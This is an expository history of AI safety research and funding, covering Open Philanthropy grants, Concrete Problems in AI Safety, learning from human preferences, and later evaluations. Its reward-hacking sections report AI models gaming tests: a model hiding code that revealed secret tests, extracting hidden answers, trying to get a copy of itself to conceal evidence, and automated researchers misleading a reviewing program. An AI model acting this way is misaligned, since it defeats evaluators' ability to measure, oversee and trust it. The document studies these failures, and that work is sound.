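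An objection about tractability had held Karnofsky back. The argument was that by the time anyone builds transformative AI, the important methods will be so different from today's that technical work done now will almost certainly be irrelevant. This is a more careful version of Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars, and it could be right even if the danger is real.

Karnofsky gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was his estimate of the date. If transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, its methods might resemble current ones, at least in that case. Suppose the chance of this is 10 percent. Suppose also that technical work done now has a 30 percent chance of being relevant if transformative AI comes that early, and a 1 percent chance if it comes later. The overall chance that the work is relevant is then

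0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.039

or about 4 percent, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the early case. A donor can therefore accept the objection for the later dates and still fund the work, as long as it suits an early arrival. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, described this as a major criterion for grants: would the work be useful if advanced AI came within about 20 years?

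The other reason was that, after more conversations about open technical problems, Karnofsky thought many were worth working on regardless of when advanced AI might arrive. One example was reward tampering, which a system might not discover until it was quite sophisticated and had a lot of real-world data. Such a system could therefore pass every test and still go wrong in use.

Karnofsky also argued that funding research would increase the number of people who understood the problem, even if the research came to nothing. On its own, this argument would justify paying clever people to work on almost anything. He partly answered that objection by saying that the field would grow best if the work was good and plausibly useful.

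Ten years later, the objection looks wrong about some research, though so far right about other research. In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind published joint work on learning from human feedback, in which a system tries behaviours, a person rates them, and the ratings guide what it learns. Dewey thought this work very promising, though Open Philanthropy had no direct role in it. Companies later used the method to train chatbots such as ChatGPT, so safety researchers had worked on an important technique several years before the systems that made it famous. The method also made those chatbots better products, which makes it harder to claim that it reduced risk overall.

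MIRI's theoretical research has done worse by this standard. Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed in 2016 that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning, which has since produced the most capable systems.

Events have made the 10 percent estimate look cautious, although nobody can score it before 2036, and even then a single outcome could not refute "at least 10 percent". Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that people who expected advanced AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. Berger had spent most of his time there on global health and American policy, and had at first doubted that his colleagues' work on AI was as important or tractable as they thought. The Metaculus forecast of 2032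 also falls within Karnofsky's 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 does not, but it is compatible with a substantial chance by 2036.

### The first large grants

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to start Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* explains the decision. Staff thought a centre at a major university would make safety a normal part of AI research and make it easier for other researchers to move into the subject. They also knew of no comparably senior academic as focused on these risks as Russell.

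The money probably made a difference, because Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding. He already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, but he had committed most of it or soon would. Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast, which few funders do. It gave a 50 percent chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's advisers. In 2021 it renewed the grant with almost $12 million over another five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

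MIRI was much harder to assess, because few outsiders had the background to judge its work. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi might put the chance that it is a 7 at 10 percent, even though the digit is already fixed.

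Four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers, seven of them professors, read MIRI's papers, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make AI safer. With one or two exceptions, the reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had put mainstream researchers off the subject. MIRI had predicted that, without time for much more discussion, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress.

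Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave it $500,000 instead. Open Philanthropy's staff thought they might be wrong about the research, since MIRI had worked on the problem for years when almost nobody else did. They valued having some researchers who were unusually pessimistic about standard methods. They also wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing on how to give machines the right goals, and to compensate MIRI's staff for time spent on the review. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date.

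A year later Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. It mainly cited a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical uncertainty by an outstanding machine-learning researcher. Its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical on balance, but it was asking whether the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. One well-qualified enthusiast can matter more than the average opinion on that question, even though one enthusiastic review after several lukewarm ones is weak evidence that research is good.

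In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected to stop funding the Machine Intelligence Research Institute within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. In February 2019 it gave the institute another $2,652,500 over two years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, which lists a Committee for Effective Altruism Support as the investigator.

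In 2017 Open Philanthropy made its largest early grant to OpenAI, which was mostly trying to make AI more capable. The grant was $30 million over three years, about three times Russell's first centre grant and MIRI's 2016 and 2017 grants combined. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership instead. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week and, with one other board member, oversee its work on safety and governance.

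Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its representative's role at OpenAI rather than from how OpenAI spent the money. It reasoned that AI risk matters most if transformative AI comes early, and that a leading laboratory would then have far more influence than groups that only study risk. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the representative's influence on OpenAI's behaviour outweighs the effect of the money in speeding up its work.

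In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter who had discussed the decision with Karnofsky thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit company before 2019. Another participant asked whether OpenAI might have run out of money before it was successful enough to attract $1 billion from Microsoft. That seems unlikely, since OpenAI's first backers had committed $1 billion, although OpenAI had not necessarily received all of it. The grant's benefits are harder to measure, because board members exert most of their influence in private.

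Open Philanthropy had a clearer idea of how to build up technical research than research on strategy and policy. Machine learning already had professors, students and conferences, and Dewey's programme could pay people in the field to work on safety. Open Philanthropy made another large grant to Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues in Montreal and planned fellowships for doctoral students. Dewey knew of no academic field with the right mix of skills to study what governments and companies should do about transformative AI, and he admitted that Open Philanthropy was not sure how to create one.

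### From millions to a billion

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In March 2026, Berger warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Later that year, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported that the organization was on track to commit over $1 billion. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

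A field with this much money is less neglected than it was in 2016, so each extra dollar should do less good unless the work has become more tractable. Coefficient thinks the work has become more tractable. In early 2025 its staff concluded that more capable AI systems had made safety experiments easier, and that the field was now short of money and people more than of promising research ideas. They also expect many new donations from people who made money in the AI boom, and want organisations to be large enough to use those donations well.

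One small early grant supports Karnofsky's hope that funding people would pay off. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Some would have done so anyway, since MATS admits only 4 to 7 percent of applicants and presumably prefers the most committed. Still, few early grants have such visible results.

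The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to start an institute. In 2016, Open Philanthropy needed twelve reviewers and a day-long meeting to decide on $500,000 for MIRI. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Deciding quickly makes sense if transformative AI may be a few years away, but it gives outsiders less opportunity to catch mistakes, which could now be far more expensive.

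### Dependence on one funder

When one funder pays for much of a field, its beliefs can determine what the field studies. Researchers whose ideas it rejects have few other places to apply, and others learn what it prefers. Open Philanthropy saw part of this problem early. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding, but admitted in 2017 that it was less comfortable with its share of its other AI grantees' funding. Karnofsky also listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations in 2016, because his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing his views.

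Open Philanthropy had close personal ties to the organisations it funded. Dewey and Beckstead, both formerly of Bostrom's institute, investigated MIRI's grant, and Dewey had also been a research associate at MIRI. Amodei and Paul Christiano advised Open Philanthropy while working at OpenAI, and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this on its page about the OpenAI grant. On the same page, it named OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading laboratories most worth working with, based largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. Their judgement of OpenAI proved right, but a funder should not have to rely on a grantee's employees to assess the grantee.

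In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped publishing most such disclosures with its grants and removed most of the earlier ones from its website, which made it harder for outsiders to check for conflicts of interest. Such ties still exist. Berger wrote in his 2026 letter that his wife had joined MATS as a research manager the previous December.

Karnofsky replied in 2016 that connections were an advantage. He thought it would be easy to do harm in this field, for example by provoking exaggerated press coverage or premature regulation, and that the best protection was to know both the leading AI researchers and the people most worried about risk. This is a good argument for having such contacts, but not for having the same few people estimate when transformative AI will come, judge the research and work for a grantee.

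Open Philanthropy hired outside reviewers for MIRI's papers and published many of their reviews. It funded MIRI partly because MIRI disagreed with most of the field. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* also says the organisation has no institutional view on AI, since its programme staff and grantees often disagree. But Open Philanthropy still chose which of the competing views to fund.

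Coefficient's money has come mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2025 Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all its causes. Over $200 million of that came from other donors, more than twice as much as in 2024. This makes the organisation less vulnerable to one couple changing their minds. It helps rejected applicants less, because the same staff also advise the new donors.

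## Concrete Problems in AI Safety and the turn to experiments

In June 2016 six researchers restated several worries about superintelligence as faults that anyone could study in ordinary machine-learning systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five problems and suggested experiments on each. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning laboratory. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. One of FLI's 2015 grants supported Christiano.

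The 2015 research list had covered some of the same topics, but its long-term part relied heavily on MIRI's reports, which few machine-learning researchers read. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), the announcement on Google's research blog, Olah called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to base the discussion on real machine-learning research.

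Amodei explained his reasons in an interview for FLI that August (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). He had found plenty of machine-learning papers on particular faults, but they were scattered and often specific to one application. He found Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work thought-provoking but far from the systems he was building. He wanted something in between. His examples came from working products. A speech recogniser that did very well on unaccented American speech did terribly on accents or background noise, and Google's photo software had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas.

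Ariel Conn, who introduced the interview, had watched four White House symposia on AI that summer. She said researchers there kept insisting that nobody should discuss long-term risks, and then described their own work on control, transparency and bias. Such people could now work on safety without taking a position on superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They supported research on misuse, privacy, fairness and the economy but left it to others.

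*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, calls *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a "landmark paper". This is evidence of the paper's reputation, but it is much harder to know how many researchers changed their plans because of it.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may choose the wrong objective, or may choose the right one but be unable to check it often enough. Even with the right objective, the system may cause harm while it learns. They illustrated these cases with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

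The wrong objective can lead to side effects. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses 1 point for each metre it travels. The direct route is 4 metres long and goes through a vase, so it earns 6 points. The route around the vase is 5 metres long and earns 5 points, so the robot breaks the vase. A 3-point penalty for breaking it would protect the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets, walls and other people's papers, and no designer can list everything the robot might damage.

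A penalty for any change to the room seems more general, but it would give the robot a reason to take away a cup of coffee that someone had put on a desk. The designer could instead penalize differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This can fail when the robot is carrying something heavy, because stopping suddenly may mean dropping it. Amodei and colleagues suggested testing such ideas in a simulated room with different obstacles each time, to see whether a system could learn to avoid damage that nobody had told it about.

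Researchers soon built tests of this kind. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of very simple simulated worlds, including one where the system has to reach its destination without doing anything irreversible. Two standard learning algorithms became good at earning the visible reward but failed where that reward left out something the designers cared about. This was unsurprising because neither algorithm had a way to handle the omission, but the results gave other researchers a baseline to improve on.

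Reward hacking also starts with a wrong objective, as with the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt. If the office robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If a designer rewards it for using bleach, because cleaning an office usually takes a lot of bleach, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues thought these cases had common causes, such as the robot seeing only part of the room. They thought researchers could study those causes rather than leave each designer to patch one mistake at a time.

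"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledged that its remedies had limits. Capping the reward removes the incentive for extreme schemes with enormous payoffs, but a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can still earn the maximum by closing its eyes. Designers could also plant a loophole on purpose and stop the system if it exploited the flaw, but a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap, avoid it and cheat somewhere less obvious.

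Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when checking its work properly takes too much time or effort. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw away sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones. If it asked its owner about every object, she might as well clean the office herself, so it has to learn from a few answers what she would say about everything else. A first experiment was to show a learning system its reward in only 10 percent of its attempts and test whether it learned nearly as well as one that saw the reward every time.

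A system also has to try unfamiliar actions to learn, and some of them are dangerous. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Engineers often deal with this by writing a fixed rule, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules are enough when only a few things can go wrong and the engineers know all of them. For a system that runs a power grid, Amodei and colleagues wanted methods that could predict danger more generally, or do most of the learning in simulation. They thought this problem, called safe exploration, was probably already the most studied of the five.

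The last problem was a change of conditions between training and use, which researchers call distributional shift. A robot that learned its job in a factory might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash a dog. It should work well in the new place, and it should also recognise when it is working badly. One existing method gives each training example *x* the weight

*w*(*x*) = *p*\*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)

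where *p*₀ is how common such examples were in training and *p*\* is how common they are in use. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training examples show carpets and the new office is half carpet. Each carpet example then gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and those ten examples account for half of the estimate of how well the robot will do. Ten examples are too few to be reliable, and if no example shows a dog, no weighting will help. The method also assumes that the right response to a given input stays the same, which nobody can check without fresh labelled examples from the office.

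### Theory first or experiments first

MIRI had published a very different agenda a year and a half earlier, on 23 December 2014 (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014), ten days before the Puerto Rico conference opened. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wanted theory to come before practice. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues any goal at all, how to keep it open to correction, and how it could learn what people value. Most of the questions they thought researchers could already tackle concerned the first problem.

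In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell ran an evolutionary search for a circuit that would oscillate at a steady rate. The search produced a radio instead, which used the tracks of the circuit board to pick up signals from nearby computers. Amodei and colleagues cited this as one of many signs that reward hacking happens in practice and could therefore be studied. Soares and Fallenstein cited it as a warning about the limits of testing. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would have left out the stray radio signals, so it would not have revealed that the search could find this solution. They expected a superintelligent system to find far stranger strategies, and concluded that no amount of testing would justify trusting it unless people also understood why it should work.

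Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that considers every possible sequence of moves and works backwards from the end. No computer can do this in full, but programmers who understand the ideal know what their shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of an ideal reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about.

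One of their puzzles shows why existing theory fell short. Two identical programs each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one refuses, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Standard reasoning treats the other program's choice as fixed, in which case refusing always earns one more point. But identical programs make the same choice, so the only possible results are 2 each or 1 each, and cooperating is better. It is hard to say in general when one choice is tied to another in this way. The second program might be the same method written in another programming language, or might match the first only 98 percent of the time.

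The argument for this approach is strongest for faults such as reward tampering, which may not appear until a system is too capable for people to correct. Soares and Fallenstein also picked subjects that ordinary AI research was unlikely to cover. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because many people were already working on it.

The chess comparison also has a weakness. Shannon's description helped because chess programs did search through moves. Nobody can find a comparable procedure by inspecting a neural network, so even a perfect account of ideal reasoning might not help an engineer predict what a particular network will do. Soares and Fallenstein responded to the worry about irrelevance by arguing that any work done in advance carries this risk, and that starting now was wiser than developing all the theory at the last minute. But experiments can start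 early too, so this is no reason to prefer theory.

An experiment on a working system is also much easier for outsiders to judge than a theory of ideal reasoning, and a laboratory can apply the result within months. Amodei and colleagues expected empirical work on practical problems to help with both short-term and long-term risks. MIRI partly adopted this approach in 2016, when it presented a second agenda, on present-day machine-learning methods, that also covered side effects. It kept its first agenda under the title *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Experiments have produced far more than theory since then, but the best argument for theory concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

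### Learning from human preferences

Christiano and Amodei took up the oversight problem the following year with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) addresses goals that are easy to recognise but very hard to write down. Few people could give a formula for a good backflip, but most can tell which of two attempts is better. Having a person rate everything the system did would have taken far too much human time, because these systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice.

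So the researchers trained a second program to predict what people would prefer. The system tried something, and a person watched two short clips and chose the better one. The predictor gave each clip a score, *R*₁ or *R*₂, and treated the chance that the person would choose the first clip as

*P* = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

If the scores are 2 and 1, the predictor calculates about a 73 percent chance that the person will choose the first clip. If she chooses the second, the predictor adjusts its scores to better match her choice. The system then trains to earn higher predicted scores and produces new clips, and the cycle repeats.

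A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. On standard simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match a system trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and the method fell well short on some games. Across the main experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the systems did. *Concrete Problems* had called for this kind of progress on oversight.

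Companies then applied the method to language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) cite over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in 2023. That is more than 1,500 times as many as the backflip took. They cite roughly 300,000 pairs for Tülu 3, an openly published model from the Allen Institute for AI.

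The predictor learns what people prefer based on what they see, and more comparisons do not solve the underlying problem that people can be wrong. OpenAI reported an early case in 2017, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

Suppose people choose a persuasive wrong answer over a dull correct one 60 percent of the time. By the formula above, the predictor will learn to score the persuasive answer about 0.4 higher. It might miss this pattern with only ten comparisons, but with a million it will learn the difference almost exactly. Training will then push the language model toward persuasive answers, even when they are wrong.

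Something similar happened on a large scale in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later suggested that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are less worried about flattery, which is easy to notice, than about work that looks convincing to everybody. One of them is Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise, such as judging whether a body of evidence shows that a new system is safe. If AI systems did this work, it could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems spotted, and a laboratory could become confident in a system that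 was not aligned. They set aside deliberate sabotage, so the argument applies even if the AI systems doing the research are honest. It is an argument about future systems rather than an experimental result, but the backflip experiment did not test oversight of tasks that are hard to judge, since anyone can see whether a robot has landed on its foot.

### Reward hacking from a boat race to GPT-5.6 Sol

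The best-known early example of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Jack Clark and Amodei, both by then at OpenAI, described it in December 2016. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. A learning system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players did on average.

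The burning boat in a video game hurt nobody, and an engineer could see the mistake by watching for a few seconds. Cheating by today's models is harder to detect and has begun to interfere with measuring what they can do. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes as the company's new flagship in a family of three models.

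METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR tested Sol on over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, Sol hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software.

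The estimate depends on what the evaluators do with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

A made-up example shows how one set of results can support such different figures. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 percent and its time horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is longer. If the four cheating attempts are left out, the rate is three out of six, or 50 percent, and the horizon is exactly 16 hours.

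Each of these rules has a problem. The usual rule may understate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if it had found no loophole. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model finds loopholes. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

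The problem predates Sol. In 2025 the same evaluators caught o3, an earlier OpenAI model, cheating in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of research tasks, where it could see the scoring code. On a larger set of software tasks, the figure was under 1 percent. So a model's rate of cheating depends a lot on the test, and METR thinks the wording of instructions matters too. OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card, according to R&D World.

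METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly. OpenAI had caught the incidents, had avoided training the model in ways that would teach it to hide its reasoning, and had told METR what it found. METR would be more worried if a later model seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. *Concrete Problems* had described this difficulty with trip wires ten years earlier. In some of the incidents, Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

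### Two later lists

Later researchers thought that the five problems left out too much. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), usually called ARCHES, Andrew Critch and David Krueger organised 29 research directions partly by how many people and how many AI systems are involved. The office robot is a single machine with, in effect, a single employer, whereas Critch and Krueger were more concerned with many systems that serve many people. For example, a hundred trading companies could each have software that does exactly what its owner intends, and the programs together could still cause a crash that none of the owners wanted. Solving alignment for one owner would not prevent this.

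*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini wrote with Schulman and Steinhardt, kept closer to *Concrete Problems*. It grouped research under robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. It dropped the separate heading for safe exploration and added one for monitoring, which included searching a model for hidden functions planted by an attacker and for abilities its developers did not expect. Systemic safety covered the institutions around a model, for example how machine learning might improve cyber defence or help officials make better decisions. This brought back some of the concern with society that the 2016 paper had deliberately set aside.

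### Handing the research to machines

By 2026 AI systems could run many of these experiments themselves. In August Chen and colleagues, two of whom are at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, described "automated alignment researchers" that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They asked these systems to reduce ten known failures in small open models. The failures included flattery, deception, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

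Five automated researchers worked on a failure at the same time. Each read a survey of earlier work, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any result. A monitoring program checked the code, and the researcher then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program scored the outcome, and the five researchers could see one another's results. This went on for up to 48 hours. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test questions, and the scoring program disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

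Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap to 1. The benchmarks were then combined with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n fractions and takes the nth root. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gets zero, while an ordinary average would give it a third. This made it hard to do well by exploiting one test.

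The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also helped on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all of the simulated conversations that Chen and colleagues used as a further check. This is better evidence than a high score on the original tests, because a method fitted only to those tests would probably have failed elsewhere.

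For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years of experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human one, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the automated researchers from a human idea made no clear difference.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, and they are right. The people each submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the machines could try again after every result. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero and also preserved the model's abilities, but a second attempt might well have fixed some of those ideas. The automated score is also the best of roughly 150. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer would come out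 about 5 points above its true value. The people also may not have been the strongest in the field. The comparison does support a division of labour in which people choose the tests, machines search through many methods, and people refine the best ones. Each automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the people earned $150 an hour.

A smaller trial more closely resembled how a laboratory might use such systems. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and 2,400 training examples, this early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released version. The audit covered only those ten failures, so the result does not show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of Anthropic's training.

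The automated researchers cheated too. A monitor, which also ran on Opus 4.8, confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most cases they resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In eight cases they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the monitor can count only the cheating it recognises, and Chen and colleagues noted that their systems were not trying hard to avoid detection.

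Chen and colleagues' main caveat is that all ten failures already have good tests. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein accepted that early advanced systems might do much of the later research, but thought people could not safely delegate work on correctability to machines that had a reason to deceive them. Bowkis and colleagues think that even honest machines could mislead people when nobody can check the answer. Chen and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing tasks where benchmarks show what works. Their automated researchers would have no score to improve for a failure that nobody has learned to measure.

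## Research on jobs, law, fairness and benefits

FLI's grants and the experiments that followed *Concrete Problems* mostly covered the technical half of the 2015 research list. The list began with economics and law, but research on those subjects developed largely elsewhere, with other funders.

### Stanford's century of reports and the Asilomar principles

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Horvitz proposed to Stanford in 2014, has its own endowment, so it can continue even if interest in AI fades. Its first panel published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in 2016. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the panel, and its members included Erik Brynjolfsson, Ryan Calo and Oren Etzioni. The panel asked how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030, for example in transport, healthcare, policing and work.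 It saw no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and it wanted more public and private funding for research on AI's effects on society.

A second panel published its report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, in 2021. By then AI had moved from the laboratory into many people's lives, and the panel gave more space to harms that were already occurring, such as disinformation and discrimination in medicine.

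In *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues drew up ten priorities from their experience of running the study. One was to monitor AI's influence on jobs and favour technology that helps people work rather than replaces them. Others concerned disinformation, the loss of university staff to industry, and slow psychological effects such as dependence on AI companions. The last concerned catastrophe, including pathogens designed with AI and "irrevocable losses of human control". Horvitz and his colleagues wanted laws to stop companies from deploying powerful systems that do not meet standards of due diligence.

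Horvitz's views on this subject had changed considerably since 2009, when he and Selman reported scepticism about any large-scale loss of control. He and his co-authors now also noted a "growing divide" between researchers who focus on short-term effects and those who focus on long-term ones, and thought both were critically important. But they did not estimate the cost of any of the ten priorities, so a funder with a limited budget would learn little from the list about where to start.

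FLI also returned to economics and law. In January 2017 it brought more than 100 people to Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. They agreed on 23 principles for AI, after FLI dropped any that fewer than 90 percent of participants supported. Later, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed the principles.

The first principle is that AI research should aim for beneficial rather than undirected intelligence. The second is that investments in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use, including hard questions in economics, law and ethics. One of these questions is how to grow prosperity through automation while people keep their resources and sense of purpose. Two further principles are that AI should benefit as many people as possible and that people should share broadly in the wealth it creates.

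The funding principle went further than the 2015 letter because it tied money for this research to money for AI itself. But it included no ratio and didn't require anyone in particular to pay. A company that spent $1 billion on AI and $1,000 on this research could have claimed to follow it.

### Which jobs, and when

One question on the 2015 list was when, and in what order, machines would take over various jobs. Frey and Osborne had already given a famous answer in *The Future of Employment* (2013), where they estimated that about 47 percent of American employment was at risk from computers.

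Frey and Osborne began with a seminar of machine-learning researchers, who labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not with the leading technology of the time. The group labelled only the occupations it was most confident about, according to slides from Technequality, a European research project. Frey and Osborne then rated how much each occupation requires three abilities that they expected to be hard to automate: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They used a statistical program to learn how these requirements related to the 70 labels and to calculate a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations.

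The 47 percent figure is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70 percent, so small changes in the probabilities can change it a lot. If half of all workers were in occupations that score 71 percent and the other half in occupations that score 69, half of employment would be at high risk. Lowering every score by two points would reduce that share to zero.

The hand labels were another weakness. The American Action Forum, a think tank, pointed out in *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* that the seminar had labelled restaurant servers as safe, but the program gave them a 94 percent chance of automation. Surveyors had been labelled as automatable, but the program gave them a 38 percent chance. It can be sensible for a program's estimate to differ from a doubtful label, but these were supposed to be the labels the researchers were surest of.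 *Behind the headline number*, a review of the method, also traces its main problems to these subjective judgements.

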